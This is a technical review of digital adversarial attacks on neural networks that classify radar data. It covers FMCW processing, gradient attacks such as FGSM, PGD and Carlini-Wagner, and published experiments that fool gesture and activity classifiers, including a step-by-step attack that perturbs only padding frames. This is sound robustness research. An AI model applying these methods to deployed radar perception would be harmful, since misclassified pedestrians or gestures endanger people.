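# Digital Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks That Read Radar Data

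## How radar data reach a neural network, and what an adversarial perturbation is

A digital adversarial attack on a radar network is a small change to the network's input numbers, calculated to make its output wrong. For example, the network may classify a pedestrian as background, or a swipe of the hand as a raised thumb. Researchers first found this effect in image recognition, and extended the work to radar once neural networks had begun to interpret radar echoes in cars, vehicle cabins and homes.

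Radar echoes go through several Fourier transforms, and often a detection threshold, before they reach a neural network, whereas a photograph reaches one more or less as the camera recorded it. Each stage of radar processing discards some information, and what an attacker can change depends on which stage the network takes its input from.

### From one chirp to a radar tensor

Modern automotive radars mostly work on the frequency-modulated continuous-wave (FMCW) principle. The transmitter sends a chirp, a tone whose frequency climbs steadily through a bandwidth $B$ in a time $T$. An object at distance $d$ returns the chirp after a delay of $2d/c$, where $c$ is the speed of light, and by then the transmitter has moved on to a higher frequency. The receiver mixes the outgoing and incoming signals and keeps the difference between them, the beat signal, which has the frequency

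$$f_b = \frac{B}{T}\cdot\frac{2d}{c}.$$

An echo's beat frequency depends on its distance, so a Fourier transform of the beat signal sorts the echoes by distance. For a signal of duration $T$, the transform can separate frequencies $1/T$ apart. *SpINRv2* (2025) substitutes this spacing into the formula relating beat frequency to distance. The duration cancels, giving a range resolution of $\Delta r = c/(2B)$, which depends only on the bandwidth $B$.

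A radar needs a series of chirps to measure velocity. Between one chirp and the next, a moving object shifts by a fraction of a wavelength $\lambda$, too little to move its echo to another range cell. The shift does change the echo's phase by $4\pi v T_{rep}/\lambda$, where $v$ is the radial velocity (the speed towards or away from the radar) and $T_{rep}$ is the time from chirp to chirp. A second Fourier transform, across $N$ chirps, separates the echoes by how fast their phase changes. This Doppler transform has a velocity resolution of $\Delta v = \lambda/(2NT_{rep})$.

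*Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar* (Engert, Zaumseil and Brandmeier, 2026), for example, studies the moments before a crash with a stationary test radar that sweeps from 76 to 77.5 GHz and sends 512 chirps, one every 60 microseconds. The bandwidth of 1.5 GHz gives a range resolution of 0.1 m. The wavelength of about 3.9 mm and the total measuring time of 31 milliseconds give a velocity resolution of 0.06 m/s. An object 10 m away produces a beat frequency of roughly 2 MHz, and if it approaches at 1 m/s, its phase turns by about 11 degrees per chirp. The radar's maximum range is only 25 m, so its range-Doppler map has about 250 by 512 cells. The sensor in *On Learning Spatial Structure from Pre-Beamforming Per-Antenna Range-Doppler Radar Measurements* (2026) covers a longer distance with coarser cells. It has 200 range cells of about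 0.33 m each, and 128 Doppler cells.

A radar measures direction with a row of receiving antennas. An echo from the side reaches one antenna slightly earlier than its neighbour, which produces a phase difference. A third Fourier transform, taken across the antennas, converts these phase differences into angles. *Exploring Radar Data Representations in Autonomous Driving* (Yao, Guan and colleagues, 2023) gives the angular resolution as $\lambda/(N_a l \cos\theta)$ for $N_a$ antennas at spacing $l$ and an object at angle $\theta$. Sixteen antennas half a wavelength apart can therefore separate objects straight ahead if they are about 7 degrees apart, or 2.5 m from side to side at a distance of 20 m. Radar resolution is much coarser in angle than in distance. 4D radars add antennas in the vertical direction to measure elevation too.

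After the three transforms, the radar data form a tensor with one complex number for each combination of range, angle and Doppler. Each number's squared magnitude is the power of the echo. Its phase carries finer information, which most later steps discard.

### Four places to take the input from

The second transform produces a range-Doppler map, a complex matrix with a magnitude and a phase in every cell. Hinderer, Riese and colleagues (2026) train a network to sharpen such maps in *Super-Resolution of Range-Doppler Maps*. They keep only the magnitude, which is enough to detect a target, although estimating its direction would require the phase. Engert and colleagues average the magnitudes over their 16 antennas before they search for targets, which makes weak echoes easier to tell from noise but removes all directional information from the map. The network in *On Learning Spatial Structure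 from Pre-Beamforming Per-Antenna Range-Doppler Radar Measurements* instead receives the full complex data, as separate real and imaginary parts for each antenna.

Networks that must place objects in space need the angle axis, and therefore the full tensor or some flattened view of it. In his thesis, Ouaknine (2022), in *Deep learning for radar data exploitation of autonomous vehicle*, computes the range-angle map by averaging power over the $B_D$ Doppler cells and converting the result to decibels:

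$$x[r,a] = 10\log_{10}\Big(\frac{1}{B_D}\sum_{d=1}^{B_D}|X[r,a,d]|^2\Big).$$

This averaging shrinks a 17 MB tensor to a 0.5 MB map and smooths out random fluctuations, but it loses the velocities and weakens the reflections. *RADE-Net* (Leitgeb, Puchleitner et al., 2026) takes maxima instead. It reduces a four-dimensional tensor of 260 MB per frame to two three-dimensional projections, one without elevation and one without Doppler, which together occupy 21 MB. An attacker who edits the full tensor can then influence the network only by changing these maxima.

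Even a partly reduced radar tensor is very large. *Reproducing and Extending RaDelft 4D Radar with Camera-Assisted Labels* (Hu, Alsakabi and colleagues, 2025) uses frames of 128 Doppler by 240 azimuth by 500 range cells. Each cell holds a power and an elevation index, so a frame contains about 30 million numbers. Over 99 percent of the cells the network has to label are empty.

For recognising people and gestures, how a movement unfolds matters more than where it happens. The usual input is a micro-Doppler spectrogram, which comes from a side branch of the chain. After the range transform, the software picks out the range cells that contain the person and applies a short-time Fourier transform (STFT) to their echo $x[n]$ over successive chirps:

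$$S(t,f) = \Big|\sum_n x[n]\,w[n-t]\,e^{-j2\pi f n}\Big|^2,$$

where $w$ is a window that slides along the recording. The processing in *Exploration of Low-Cost but Accurate Radar-Based Human Motion Direction Determination* (2025) also sums four receiving channels and applies a high-pass filter, which suppresses echoes from things that stand still. In *RadHARSimulator V1* (2025) the window covers a tenth of the recording and successive windows overlap by 90 percent, so each sample of the signal contributes to about ten neighbouring columns of the picture. The torso of a walking person appears as a strong overall Doppler shift, with the periodic traces of arms and legs superimposed.

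One can also build a spectrogram column by column from range-Doppler maps. *4D Point Splatting for mmWave Radar Micro-Doppler Differentiable Rendering* (2026) does this with a weighted sum of the power in the person's range cell and the ten cells on either side, over all antenna pairs. Either method discards the phase and the exact distance.

The sparsest input is the point cloud, and it depends on a detection step, usually a constant false alarm rate (CFAR) algorithm. For every cell of the range-Doppler map, the algorithm estimates the background from a band of reference cells around it. It skips the nearest neighbours, the guard cells, since the target's own power may have spilled into them. In the simplest variant, cell averaging, a cell counts as a detection if its power exceeds

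$$\tau = \alpha\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|x_i|^2,\qquad \alpha = N\big(P_{FA}^{-1/N}-1\big),$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_N$ are now the $N$ reference cells and $P_{FA}$ is the false-alarm probability that the designer accepts. With 32 reference cells and one false alarm in 10,000, $\alpha$ comes to 10.7: a cell must hold more than ten times the average power around it.

Ouaknine points out that discarding everything below the threshold shrinks the outlines of objects and can delete weak reflectors such as pedestrians. Yao and colleagues explain that a second object among the reference cells raises the threshold and can hide the first. Jung, Paek and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy- and Real-Time-Aware 4D Radar Preprocessing for Autonomous Driving Perception Systems*, select cells differently. They multiply each cell's power by the square of its distance, so that distant objects are less likely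 to be missed, then keep the strongest 10 percent as candidates and remove some of those with a further filter.

Each surviving cell becomes a point with a position, a radial velocity and a radar cross-section (RCS). RCS measures how strongly the object reflects radar, corrected for distance. These attributes are physically related, which limits the edits that still look like a real measurement.

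The threshold also affects how an attack can be carried out. Hinderer and colleagues note that the yes-or-no comparison is the only step in cell-averaging CFAR without a useful derivative, and they replace it with a smooth curve when they train through it. An attacker would need a similar substitute to edit the tensor ahead of a point-cloud network, but not to edit the points directly.

### Scaling, and which inputs are in use

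Raw echo power is a poor network input because the values in one map can span tens of decibels. The echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, so the same car returns a sixteenth of the power at twice the distance. Material and viewing angle add further variation. Hinderer and colleagues observe that, on a linear scale, the network can barely detect weak cells, which contribute almost nothing to its training. They compared linear magnitudes, logarithms and a power law $x^\gamma$, and the power law gave the best results overall.

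Radar power is often converted to a logarithmic scale before it reaches the network. Hu and colleagues replace the power $p$ with $\log(1+p)$, then subtract the frame's mean and divide by its standard deviation. For spectrograms, Chelouche, Dobias and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Self-supervised Vision Backbones Survives Distribution Shift*, take the logarithm, resize the image to 224 by 224 pixels, copy it into three colour channels and stretch its values between its own minimum and maximum. They do this because their networks were trained on ordinary photographs. An attack budget usually limits changes to these rescaled values. Adding a fixed amount to a value multiplies the underlying power on a logarithmic scale but adds to it on a linear scale, so equal budgets may permit different physical changes.

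*4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews the literature on 4D radar up to August 2026. Detectors that use radar alone commonly take point clouds, which they sort into vertical columns, three-dimensional cells or a view from above. Dense tensors are a less common but established input, used for example by RadarOcc, a network that predicts which parts of the surrounding space are occupied. Tensors are less common partly because many road-driving datasets release only processed point clouds. Jung and colleagues see a growing use of tensors because they preserve more information, though their size burdens a vehicle's computer.

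Wu and colleagues also warn that radar inputs have no common standard. Antenna layout, waveform and CFAR settings all alter the data, so a network may learn one sensor's processing instead of anything general about radar. Similarly, an attack result from one sensor may not apply to others.

### The perturbation and its budget

Let $x$ be the array that a network $f$ receives, $y$ the correct label and $J(f(x),y)$ the loss, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from $y$. An adversarial perturbation is an array $\delta$ of the same shape for which $f(x+\delta)$ is wrong although $\delta$ is small. "Small" needs a definition, and most of the literature borrows it from images: a norm of $\delta$ may not exceed a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$. The two usual norms are

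$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i|\delta_i|,\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\delta_i^2}.$$

An $\ell_\infty$ budget limits the change to any single cell but lets every cell change at once. An $\ell_2$ budget limits the total change, which the attacker may spread over many cells or concentrate in a few. The values of the two budgets are not interchangeable. Changing every cell of a 250 by 512 map by 0.01 gives an $\ell_\infty$ norm of 0.01 and an $\ell_2$ norm of 3.6, and the $\ell_2$ norm grows with the size of the map.

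The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced for images, takes a single step:

$$x' = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(f(x),y))\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x J$ shows whether the loss rises or falls, and how fast, as each cell's value increases. For a small perturbation $\delta$, the loss grows by about $\delta\cdot\nabla_x J$. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, this product is largest when every cell changes by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its gradient, which is why the formula uses the sign of the gradient. Clipping keeps the values in the permitted range, here 0 to 1.

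Take a toy map of four cells and a classifier that answers "pedestrian" when the weighted sum $s$ of the cells is positive. The loss rises as $s$ falls, so FGSM moves each cell against the sign of its weight $w$. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$:

$$x=\begin{bmatrix}0.80&0.10\\0.20&0.30\end{bmatrix},\quad w=\begin{bmatrix}1&-2\\-1&-1\end{bmatrix},\quad s=0.80-0.20-0.20-0.30=0.10$$

$$x'=\begin{bmatrix}0.75&0.15\\0.25&0.35\end{bmatrix},\quad s'=0.75-0.30-0.25-0.35=-0.15$$

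The model no longer detects the pedestrian. The drop of 0.25 in the score equals $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. On a real map that sum runs over many thousands of cells, so tiny changes to individual cells add up.

Real networks are not linear, and the gradient at $x$ may mislead a few steps away. The basic iterative method (BIM) and projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore take many smaller steps of size $\eta$ and recompute the gradient each time:

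$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(x^{(k)}+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(f(x^{(k)}),y))\big).$$

The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ maps the result to the nearest array that is within both the budget around the original $x$ and the permitted range of values. BIM starts at $x$, while PGD normally starts at a random point within the budget. Attackers often run PGD from several such points and keep the best result.

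The Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W) turns the question round and searches for the smallest change that produces the wanted error. In its $\ell_2$ form, for a target class $t$, it solves

$$\min_\delta\ \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\cdot\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t}Z_i(x+\delta)-Z_t(x+\delta),\,-\kappa\Big),\qquad x+\delta\in[0,1]^n,$$

where $n$ is the number of cells and $Z_i$ is the network's raw score for class $i$. The second term keeps falling until class $t$ leads all others by a margin $\kappa$. The attacker tries several values of the constant $c$ and keeps the smallest successful perturbation. Because the attack has no fixed budget, a high success rate means little until one knows how large the changes were.

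### What the attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong output, while a targeted attack must produce one chosen error, which is harder. To make FGSM, BIM or PGD targeted, the attacker replaces $y$ with the target class and reverses the sign of the step, which lowers the loss for that class. A universal perturbation is a single array $v$ within the budget that causes errors on most inputs when added unchanged to each, so the attacker does not have to compute a new gradient for every frame. Researchers usually measure all these attacks by the attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which the attack reaches its goal. This rate depends on which inputs are counted, and an untargeted attack looks stronger if they include inputs that the network had already misclassified.

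All the formulas above need the gradient, so they assume a white-box attacker, who has the trained network and its weights. An attacker without the weights can mount a transfer attack, computing the perturbation on a surrogate network and hoping that it also works on the real one. *Investigating the significance of adversarial attacks and their relation to interpretability* (Ozbulak, Vandersmissen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three such black-box situations for radar: the attacker knows the network's architecture and has similar training data; has the actual training data but doesn't know the architecture; or has only similar data and a comparable model. Some of these give the attacker enough inside knowledge that other authors would call them gray-box, a category that Vassilev, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists between white-box and black-box.

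A digital attack assumes that the attacker can edit the data array directly. Ozbulak and colleagues name three points in a smart home where this could happen: when the radar frames are generated, while they travel from the sensor to the local server, and just before the network processes them. Whether a transmitter or reflector in the scene could cause the same edit is a separate question, because its signal would first have to pass through the mixer, the Fourier transforms and, for point clouds, the CFAR threshold.

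## 2019–2021: Image attacks applied to range profiles and range-Doppler sequences

Early attacks on radar classifiers used methods from image recognition almost unchanged, treating each echo strength as a pixel value. Much of this work targeted classifiers of aircraft and military vehicles, but the most detailed experiment of the period, by Ozbulak and colleagues, attacked the recognition of hand gestures in a smart home.

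### Range profiles and simulated returns

A high-resolution range profile is one of the simplest radar pictures of an object. A radar with a large bandwidth divides an aircraft into many range cells, and the profile lists the echo strength in each. Different aircraft have strong reflectors in different places, so a network can learn to distinguish them by their profiles.

In 2019 Yuan, Wan and Chen attacked a convolutional neural network (CNN), which slides small learned filters along its input. The network distinguished three aircraft, the Yak-42, the An-26 and the Cessna S/II. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Intelligent Radar Image Recognition Countermeasures*, classify the attack as white-box and untargeted, with changes allowed in every range cell. Wan's 2020 doctoral thesis added targeted attacks involving the same aircraft.

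Huang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial attacks on deep-learning-based radar range profile target recognition*, tested white-box and black-box attacks using range profiles from MSTAR, a public collection of radar images of military vehicles. For a single profile, they found an untargeted perturbation by binary search and a targeted one by an iterative method. They then built untargeted universal perturbations by aggregating several single-profile perturbations, and targeted ones by rescaling a single-profile perturbation. The universal perturbations also worked on other profiles and other networks. Adversarial perturbations harmed recognition more than random noise did, a useful control because a radar classifier has to cope with noise anyway.

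Gao and colleagues object that both groups worked only on the digital data and ignored whether any device could produce such changes. Editing every range cell can add an echo at a distance where the target has no reflector.

A slightly earlier study from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, now in the US defence archive, put the perturbation in a different place. Goodwin, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Robust Representations for Automatic Target Recognition*, simulated a synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes from many points along an aircraft's flight path into one sharp image. Their network classified four shapes: a cylinder, a cone, a cylinder with a dome, and an hourglass. They simulated 715 objects of various sizes and 1,000 images of each. They applied FGSM to the complex signal $s$ that the radar receives, before the processing $g$ that turns it into an image:

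$$x' = g(s+\eta),\qquad \eta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_s J(f(g(s)),y)\big),\qquad \varepsilon = 0.001.$$

The gradient has to pass back through the image formation, so every change to the image corresponds to some change in the received signal. Goodwin and colleagues used the perturbed examples to train a more robust network. They measured robustness with DeepFool, another gradient method, which searches for the smallest change to each image that alters its class. They divided the $\ell_2$ norm of that change by the norm of the image. The average for the ordinary network was 0.0201, so changes of about 2 percent were typically enough to alter the class. Training on perturbed signals raised the average to 0.0213 but lowered accuracy from 89.6 to 87.1 percent. When they also trained the network to give similar objects similar internal features, robustness reached 0.0224 and accuracy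 88.9 percent.

These gains are small relative to the stated uncertainties of 0.0011 to 0.0026. The network was also trained on perturbed signals but tested on perturbed images. The study is therefore stronger evidence that small changes fool such a network than that this training prevents it. Goodwin and colleagues note that FGSM spreads slight changes over the whole signal, which may not match the effect of anything an adversary could add to a target, such as a bolt, a groove or an antenna.

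### Gestures as a greyscale film

Ozbulak and colleagues attacked networks that recognise six hand gestures from a sequence of range-Doppler maps. The dataset has 2,347 recordings of nine people, made with a 77 GHz FMCW radar. According to the data page of the Belgian research centre imec, 28 minutes of recording contain about 25,200 frames, or 15 per second. Each network input has 50 frames of 80 by 126 cells, or 504,000 numbers covering 3.3 seconds.

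Gestures vary in length, so Ozbulak and colleagues kept only the middle 50 frames of longer recordings and padded shorter ones with copies of one frame. This frame is the median over all recordings, which they chose to avoid favouring any gesture. They describe 50 frames as the average length of most recordings, but at 15 frames per second the average gesture of 2.16 seconds fills only about 32. The frame counts below are the average durations multiplied by the frame rate.

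| Gesture | Recordings | Average duration | Frames with gesture | Padding frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drumming | 390 | 2.92 s | 44 | 6 |
| Shaking | 360 | 3.03 s | 45 | 5 |
| Swiping left | 436 | 1.60 s | 24 | 26 |
| Swiping right | 384 | 1.71 s | 26 | 24 |
| Thumb up | 409 | 1.85 s | 28 | 22 |
| Thumb down | 368 | 2.06 s | 31 | 19 |

The experiment compares three networks. The smallest, a 3D-CNN with about 650,000 parameters, has filters that extend over time as well as range and velocity. ResNeXt has 8.1 million parameters and skip connections, which carry data past some of its layers. The CNN-LSTM has 17.8 million parameters. It analyses each frame separately, then combines the results in a long short-term memory (LSTM) layer, which is designed for sequences.

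Ozbulak and colleagues trained each network twice, once on 1,050 recordings from four people and once on 1,297 recordings from the other five. They could then compute an attack on one version and use it against the version trained on different people. Separating the people makes the test more realistic, but the networks were not very accurate even without an attack. The 3D-CNN classified 74 percent of test recordings correctly, ResNeXt 72 percent and the CNN-LSTM 67 percent.

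The attacker faced three constraints. First, values had to stay between 0.31 and 0.83, the range of the actual data, although the maps nominally run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Second, every value had to match one of the 256 levels of a greyscale image, about 130 of which fall within that range. Third, the attacker had only one second to compute each perturbation. The supplement gives no formula for converting echo power into grey levels, so a given change cannot be converted to decibels.

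### From full access to a surrogate network

All the attacks were targeted. BIM changed each value by 0.0015 per step, or about 0.4 of a grey level, and C&W used a margin of $\kappa = 20$. Ozbulak and colleagues report the success rate for 1,000 attacks and the median size of the changes, but set no common perturbation budget.

In the table, "other people" means that the network under attack had learned from the other group's recordings.

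| Computed on → used against | BIM success | BIM ℓ2 | BIM ℓ∞ | C&W success | C&W ℓ2 | C&W ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D-CNN, white-box | 100% | 0.79 | 0.003 | 97% | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| ResNeXt, white-box | 100% | 0.19 | 0.003 | 99% | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| 3D-CNN → 3D-CNN, other people | 79% | 2.27 | 0.006 | 54% | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| ResNeXt → ResNeXt, other people | 35% | 0.24 | 0.006 | 31% | 0.20 | 0.01 |
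| 3D-CNN → ResNeXt, same data | 35% | 2.24 | 0.009 | 30% | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| ResNeXt → 3D-CNN, same data | 28% | 0.24 | 0.006 | 27% | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| 3D-CNN → ResNeXt, other people | 30% | 3.12 | 0.012 | 21% | 0.87 | 0.03 |
| ResNeXt → 3D-CNN, other people | 19% | 0.22 | 0.006 | 18% | 0.21 | 0.02 |

With full access to the network, the attacks nearly always worked. The changes were also tiny. An $\ell_2$ norm of 0.79 over 504,000 cells corresponds to a root-mean-square change per cell of

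$$\frac{0.79}{\sqrt{504{,}000}} \approx 0.001.$$

That is about a quarter of a grey level. If the attacker spread it evenly, rounding to whole grey levels would erase it, so the surviving changes must be uneven. Shifting only 8 percent of the cells by one grey level each would give the same norm.

On these two networks, BIM's perturbations had larger $\ell_2$ norms but smaller $\ell_\infty$ norms than C&W's. BIM's sign function changes strongly and weakly influential cells by the same amount at each step, while C&W can make a few large changes where they have the most effect. Ozbulak and colleagues had observed the same difference on images.

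The CNN-LSTM was no safer than the other two networks. In white-box attacks, BIM fooled it in 100 percent of attempts and C&W in 84 percent. Perturbations computed on the other networks fooled it in 19 to 38 percent of cases, depending on the attack and the training data.

A network that misclassifies clean recordings will sometimes give the attacker's chosen answer by accident, so these transfer rates need a baseline. The 3D-CNN misclassifies 26 percent of clean test recordings. If those errors were spread evenly over the five wrong gestures, the network would give a randomly chosen target in about 5 percent of cases without any attack. The lowest transfer rates in the table, 18 and 19 percent, are well above that, but they include some successes that would have occurred without an attack. Ozbulak and colleagues report no test with random noise of the same size, the control that Huang and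 colleagues used for range profiles.

### How much the one-second limit explains

In one second, a single Titan X graphics card could run about 200 iterations of BIM or 72 of C&W on the 3D-CNN. ResNeXt takes seven to nine times as long to make a prediction. If computing its gradients takes proportionally longer too, the attacker had time for only 20 to 30 iterations of BIM or about ten of C&W. BIM succeeded more often than C&W in almost every comparison, although C&W is the more sophisticated attack. After running additional experiments, Ozbulak and colleagues attributed this mainly to the time limit.

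BIM perturbations computed on one CNN-LSTM fooled another, trained on other people, only 13 percent of the time, while perturbations from the small 3D-CNN fooled the same kind of target 26 percent of the time. Ozbulak and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the slower computation. This is a likely reason, since knowing the target's architecture should help an attacker.

The limit may also partly explain why ResNeXt's perturbations transferred with much smaller changes than those of the 3D-CNN, a result Ozbulak and colleagues connect with earlier findings on skip connections. A network that allows few steps in a second offers less opportunity to build up large perturbations, and the medians for transfer cover only successful attacks. A comparison with equal numbers of steps, or equal budgets, would separate the two explanations. The white-box results avoid this problem because BIM succeeded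 every time on both networks, and ResNeXt still needed only about a quarter of the $\ell_2$ change that the 3D-CNN did.

The transfer rates therefore apply to an attacker with little time, and one with more time or faster hardware might do better. Whether the time limit is realistic depends on where the attacker alters the data. Ozbulak and colleagues set it because they assume that the frames reach the network without delay. But BIM and C&W adjust all 50 frames together, so the attacker can't compute the change to the first frame before seeing the last. The attack therefore suits someone who can edit the complete recording on the home server just before classification. An intruder altering frames one by one on their way from the sensor would need a different method.

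### Changing only the padding

A perturbation prepared in advance would avoid the time limit. With this in mind, Ozbulak and colleagues devised an attack that leaves every frame of the gesture untouched and changes only the padding after it. Let $X$ be a gesture of $\ell$ frames and $P$ the normal padding frame. The attack proceeds as follows:

1. Start with a sequence $M$ of 50 copies of $P$.
2. Append frames $\ell+1$ to 50 of $M$ to the gesture, so that the input again has 50 frames.
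3. Compute the gradient of the target gesture's score $Z_t$ with respect to the input.
4. Find the three padding frames that differ least from $P$ so far, and change only those, in the direction that raises the score.
5. Repeat until the network reports the target gesture, while keeping the total $\ell_2$ change small.

The update in step 4 is

$$M_{n+1} = M_n + \alpha\,\nabla Z_t\big([X,\,M_n^{\ell+1},\dots,M_n^{50}]\big)\odot K,$$

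where $\alpha$ is the step size, $\odot$ multiplies the arrays cell by cell, and the mask $K$ contains ones in the three selected frames and zeros elsewhere. Without the mask, the changes piled up in a few frames and did not reliably fool the network. Selecting more than three frames at a time gave comparable results, but three transferred best.

| Computed on → used against | BIM success | Padding success |
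|---|---|---|
| 3D-CNN, white-box | 100% | 84% |
| ResNeXt, white-box | 100% | 74% |
| CNN-LSTM, white-box | 100% | 78% |
| 3D-CNN → 3D-CNN, other people | 79% | 68% |
| ResNeXt → ResNeXt, other people | 35% | 51% |
| CNN-LSTM → CNN-LSTM, other people | 13% | 73% |
| 3D-CNN → ResNeXt, same data | 35% | 48% |
| ResNeXt → 3D-CNN, same data | 28% | 28% |
| 3D-CNN → ResNeXt, other people | 30% | 41% |
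| ResNeXt → 3D-CNN, other people | 19% | 25% |

Long gestures resist this attack because their recordings have few or no padding frames for it to change. The average drumming or shaking recording has five or six, and many have none. If durations are roughly normally distributed, about a third of these recordings last longer than 50 frames and so have no padding. The attack would then be impossible on 11 percent of the whole collection. Ozbulak and colleagues give the same reason for a ceiling of 80 percent in the white-box case, although their table shows 84 percent for the 3D-CNN.

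In most transfer tests the padding attack did better than BIM, but it also made larger changes. Its median $\ell_2$ norm was between 3.1 and 5.6 for the 3D-CNN and ResNeXt. For a swipe to the left with 26 padding frames, a norm of 3.34 means an average change of about 0.0065 per padding cell, or 1.7 grey levels. When perturbations computed on ResNeXt were used on a 3D-CNN trained on other people, padding did six percentage points better than BIM, but its median norm was 25 times as large (5.47 compared with 0.22).

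Such changes are still hard to see. Ozbulak and colleagues show 15 altered padding frames with a combined $\ell_2$ norm of 4.75, in which the average change is only about three grey levels per cell. Elsewhere, their supplement understates the change per frame by dividing a norm of 3.45 by 30 frames to get 0.115. Because the squares of $\ell_2$ norms add, the correct figure for an even spread is $3.45/\sqrt{30}$, or 0.63.

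Ozbulak and colleagues also say that an attacker needs to compute the padding only once and can then reuse it. Their results show that a suitable padding usually exists for a given recording, but do not clearly establish that one padding works on many. The equations optimise the padding for one gesture $X$, and the success rates come from 1,000 optimisations.

The attack plausibly works because the networks saw exactly the same padding throughout training, so nothing trained them to ignore variations in it. The weakness should be easy to remove. The software inserts the padding itself, so it could compare those frames with the stored median frame, or overwrite them, immediately before classification. It can't do either with the gesture frames, because their correct values aren't known in advance.

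### Perturbed frames and important frames

The C&W perturbations that transferred between the two versions of the 3D-CNN changed the frames with the gesture much more than the padding at the end of the 50 frames. Ozbulak and colleagues suspected that the attack concentrates on the frames that matter most for recognition.

To test this, they replaced one frame at a time with the median frame and recorded how much the raw score for the correct gesture changed. They call this change the frame's importance. Important frames also tended to receive large perturbations. They then compared importance with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a late layer of a network to produce a heat map of the regions that support its answer. The heat maps were strongest in the important frames, and within a frame they usually highlighted the cells with the most radar activity.

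The agreement is less informative than it appears, because part of it could come from the contrast between gesture and padding frames. Ozbulak and colleagues plot all three quantities by frame number, and the padding always comes at the end. Each padding frame is already the median frame, so replacing it with the median frame changes nothing and its importance is always zero. A stronger test would look only at the frames within each gesture.

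The padding attack also shows that a frame's importance is an incomplete guide to its vulnerability. The attack changed only frames with zero importance, yet it made the 3D-CNN misclassify the gesture in 84 percent of cases. Replacing a frame with normal padding measures how much the network relies on the information already in that frame, but an attacker can also add new information. A defence that protected only the important frames would not stop this attack.

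Ozbulak and colleagues chose Grad-CAM partly because it leaves the input unchanged. They saw methods that explain a prediction by altering the input as risky, since even a small change to a range-Doppler map may make it invalid as radar data. The same concern applies to their attacks, because the box constraint keeps each value within the range found in the recordings but doesn't ensure that the values in neighbouring cells and successive frames could have come from one moving hand.

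## 2022: Time shifts, filtering and the choice of input representation

The gesture experiments measured a perturbation by how much it changed individual cells. In 2022 two groups studied other factors: when the perturbation begins relative to the echo, which frequencies it contains, and which transform the data pass through before reaching the network. These can determine whether an attack works, even when the perturbation budget stays the same.

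### Activity recognition from complex spectrograms

Czerkawski, Clemente and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of Deep Neural Networks for Micro-Doppler Radar Classification*, attacked networks that recognise what a person in a room is doing. They used a public dataset of 1,752 FMCW recordings of six activities: walking, sitting down, standing up, picking up an object, drinking and falling. They summed the echo over the range cells, computed an STFT with a 64-sample window that advanced 16 samples at a time, and resampled the result to 128 by 128 cells. The networks received the real and imaginary parts of the STFT as two channels, so each input had 32,768 numbers.

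Keeping the phase makes these numbers sensitive to changes unrelated to the activity. *Corruption Robustness Analysis of Radar Micro-Doppler Classification for Human Activity Recognition* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024), which uses the same dataset, gives the radar's frequency as 5.8 GHz, so its wavelength is 52 mm. If a person stands 13 mm further away, the echo travels an extra half wavelength and every value it contributes changes sign. That harmless change has a norm twice that of the echo, far beyond any small perturbation budget.

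Czerkawski and colleagues compared two CNNs, a larger Model A and a smaller Model B. They trained both on the same half of the recordings, used a quarter for validation and tested on the remaining quarter, about 438 recordings. During training, they added Gaussian noise as strong as the signal to discourage the networks from relying on fine detail. Without an attack, Model A classified 86 percent of the test recordings correctly and Model B 89 percent.

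The attack was untargeted PGD. According to a 2024 version of the paper, it ran for 20 steps and could change each value by at most 0.1. Accuracy fell to 0.00 on both networks. Neither version gives the scale of the STFT values, so one can't tell what fraction of a typical value 0.1 represents. Czerkawski and colleagues also tested only this one limit. The result therefore shows that a successful perturbation within the limit exists for essentially every test recording, but not how much smaller the perturbation could have been.

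Training with such strong noise gave no protection because small changes add up when they all push the score the same way, as in the toy map of four cells. Over $n$ equally influential values, their combined effect is proportional to $n\varepsilon$. If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel, and the typical effect is proportional to only $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$. With 32,768 values, the first effect is about 181 times the second. A network can therefore learn to tolerate a lot of random noise and still fail against a much weaker perturbation that follows its gradient.

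The same group also tested how well such networks cope with noise alone. In *A Novel Micro-Doppler Coherence Loss for Deep Learning Radar Applications*, Czerkawski, Ilioudis and colleagues (2024) added noise with about three times the power of the signal to the same recordings. Their ordinary classifier was still correct in 48 percent of cases, and one pre-trained to preserve the rhythm of movements was correct in 61 percent. The training procedure differed from that of the networks attacked with PGD, so the results are only roughly comparable.

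### Moving the recording in time and in velocity

Czerkawski and colleagues also changed the inputs without using a gradient, by starting them slightly later. They resampled each test spectrogram to 148 columns and kept 128 consecutive columns, starting at any column from 0 to 20. With the worst starting point for each recording, accuracy fell from 0.86 to 0.76 for Model A and from 0.89 to 0.77 for Model B.

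Some of this loss may have causes other than the shift. Resampling to 148 columns stretches the movement by 16 percent, and each cut omits about a seventh of the recording. The size of the shift is unclear too. Czerkawski and colleagues put one step at 4 milliseconds, or 8 for some longer recordings, so 20 steps last at most 160 milliseconds. But Zhou and colleagues describe the recordings as 10 seconds long. If the 148 columns covered all 10 seconds, each step would last 68 milliseconds and 20 steps would last 1.35 seconds, long enough to cut off part of a fall. The two descriptions agree only if the networks received a small portion of each recording.

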